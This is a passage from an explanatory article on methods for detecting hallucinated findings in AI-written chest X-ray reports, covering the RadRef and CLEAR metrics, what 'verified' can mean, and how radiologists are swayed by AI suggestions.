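RadRef compares the resulting probability *I* with the draft. Reporting a finding as present scores *I* − 0.75, reporting it as absent scores 0.25 − *I*, and not mentioning it scores 0. The final score gives more weight to findings that matter for the doctor's question and to those about which the image model is confident. A separate count, RadRef-FF, lists the findings that the draft reports as present although their probability is below 0.25. Before weighting, a statement about pneumothorax would score as follows:

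| Probability of pneumothorax | "Pneumothorax" | "No pneumothorax" | Would RadRef-FF count "pneumothorax" as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.73 | +0.23 | Yes |
| 0.36 | −0.39 | −0.11 | No |
| 0.80 | +0.05 | −0.55 | No |

If the image models also mistake the bulla for a pneumothorax, their descriptions can count in favor of the false sentence and against a correct denial. If two of the five descriptions repeated the mistake, the probability would rise to at least 0.4, enough to keep the sentence off the list of false findings.

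RadRef did nearly as well as some methods that have a reference report. On ReXVal, where the drafts are other patients' reports, it ranked 73.1% of the pairs it could separate in the same order as the radiologists did, compared with 73.9% for GREEN, which has a reference report. RadRef's agreement with the radiologists fell when the researchers swapped in other patients' X-rays, so it does use the image.

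RadRef-FF was less successful at finding false statements in model-written reports. Two radiologists marked the errors in 100 such reports. RadRef-FF agreed with one of them on 53.4% of comparisons between reports and with the other on 61.7%, where chance would give 50%. CRIMSON, which had the reference reports, agreed with both on about 76%. The radiologists often disagreed with each other, but CRIMSON's result suggests that this doesn't fully explain RadRef-FF's lower agreement.

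The results depend heavily on the image model. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced MedGemma-27B with the smaller MedGemma-4B, agreement on ReXVal fell from 73.1% to 43.3%, below chance. The smaller model assigned an average probability of 0.75 to findings that the draft reported but the reference report denied, compared with 0.30 for the larger model. Even with the larger model, 23.4% of radiologists' reports scored worse than an empty report.

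RadRef also ignores side and severity. It would accept "large right pleural effusion" for the patient with a small left one.

### Phrases that don't depend on the image

Zou and colleagues look for visually irrelevant hallucinations, plausible statements that lack support in the image or conflict with it. Their detector from October 2026, CLEAR, shares its name with the text-only benchmark mentioned earlier. It splits a report into phrases and uses MAIRA-2 to mark the region each phrase seems to describe. It then blurs that region and has the original model write the report again. A phrase that reappears in the new report may not have come from the image. CLEAR combines this check with a measure of how well the phrase matches the image before and after blurring.

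On MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR's AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.80 for the four vision-language models tested, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for RadFlag. Here too, language models produced the labels by comparing the output with reference text. Zou and colleagues kept only labels that two language models agreed on, which probably removed some of the harder cases.

They also built a smaller test of 100 true phrases, each paired with a false version that changed one detail, such as the side or severity. Two clinicians checked all 200 phrases against the images. On the phrases from reports, CLEAR scored 0.80 and RadFlag 0.77, a much smaller gap than on most of the larger tests.

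Negative and normal statements were involved in 79.6% of CLEAR's false alarms and 87.4% of the hallucinations it missed. The paper does not compare these shares with how common such statements are overall, which limits what they show. These statements are difficult because blurring part of a healthy lung may not change a model's correct statement of "no pneumothorax".

CLEAR could make the opposite error on the false pneumothorax. Blurring the top of the right lung would hide the bulla, and the model might then stop reporting a pneumothorax. The sentence would appear visually grounded because the model did base it on the image, even though it is wrong.

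### What does "verified" mean?

Software that labels a sentence "verified" may have checked any of several things:

| Confirmed by | What this shows | How the false pneumothorax could pass |
|---|---|---|
| A report | The sentence agrees with a radiologist's text | The radiologist made the same mistake |
| Another model | Two models agree | Both misread the bulla |
| A marked image region | The sentence refers to a particular place | The box surrounds the bulla |
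| A radiologist | A trained reader accepted the sentence | The draft influenced the reader |

In a large chest X-ray study described in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), readers identified false-positive findings in 9.7% of their ratings of radiologists' reports and 11.3% of their ratings of AI reports.

Even when a report exists, a verifier may not use it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues studied verifiers that check a statement against both the patient's report and a cited medical text. The text might correctly state that a disease does not enlarge the heart, but that doesn't show that this patient's heart is normal. The usual tests remove or replace only the cited text, so a verifier can pass them while ignoring the patient's report. Verifiers trained without examples that contradicted the report passed these tests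 but accepted 83.0% of the AI-written statements that the report contradicted. Including such examples in training reduced the figure to 23.9%.

A radiologist can look at the X-ray itself, but seeing an AI suggestion first can change the reading. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The suggestions were simulated BI-RADS categories and were wrong unusually often, so a fluent report in a real hospital could have a larger or smaller effect. Reading the X-ray before opening the draft would make the radiologist's check more independent, but would also save less time.
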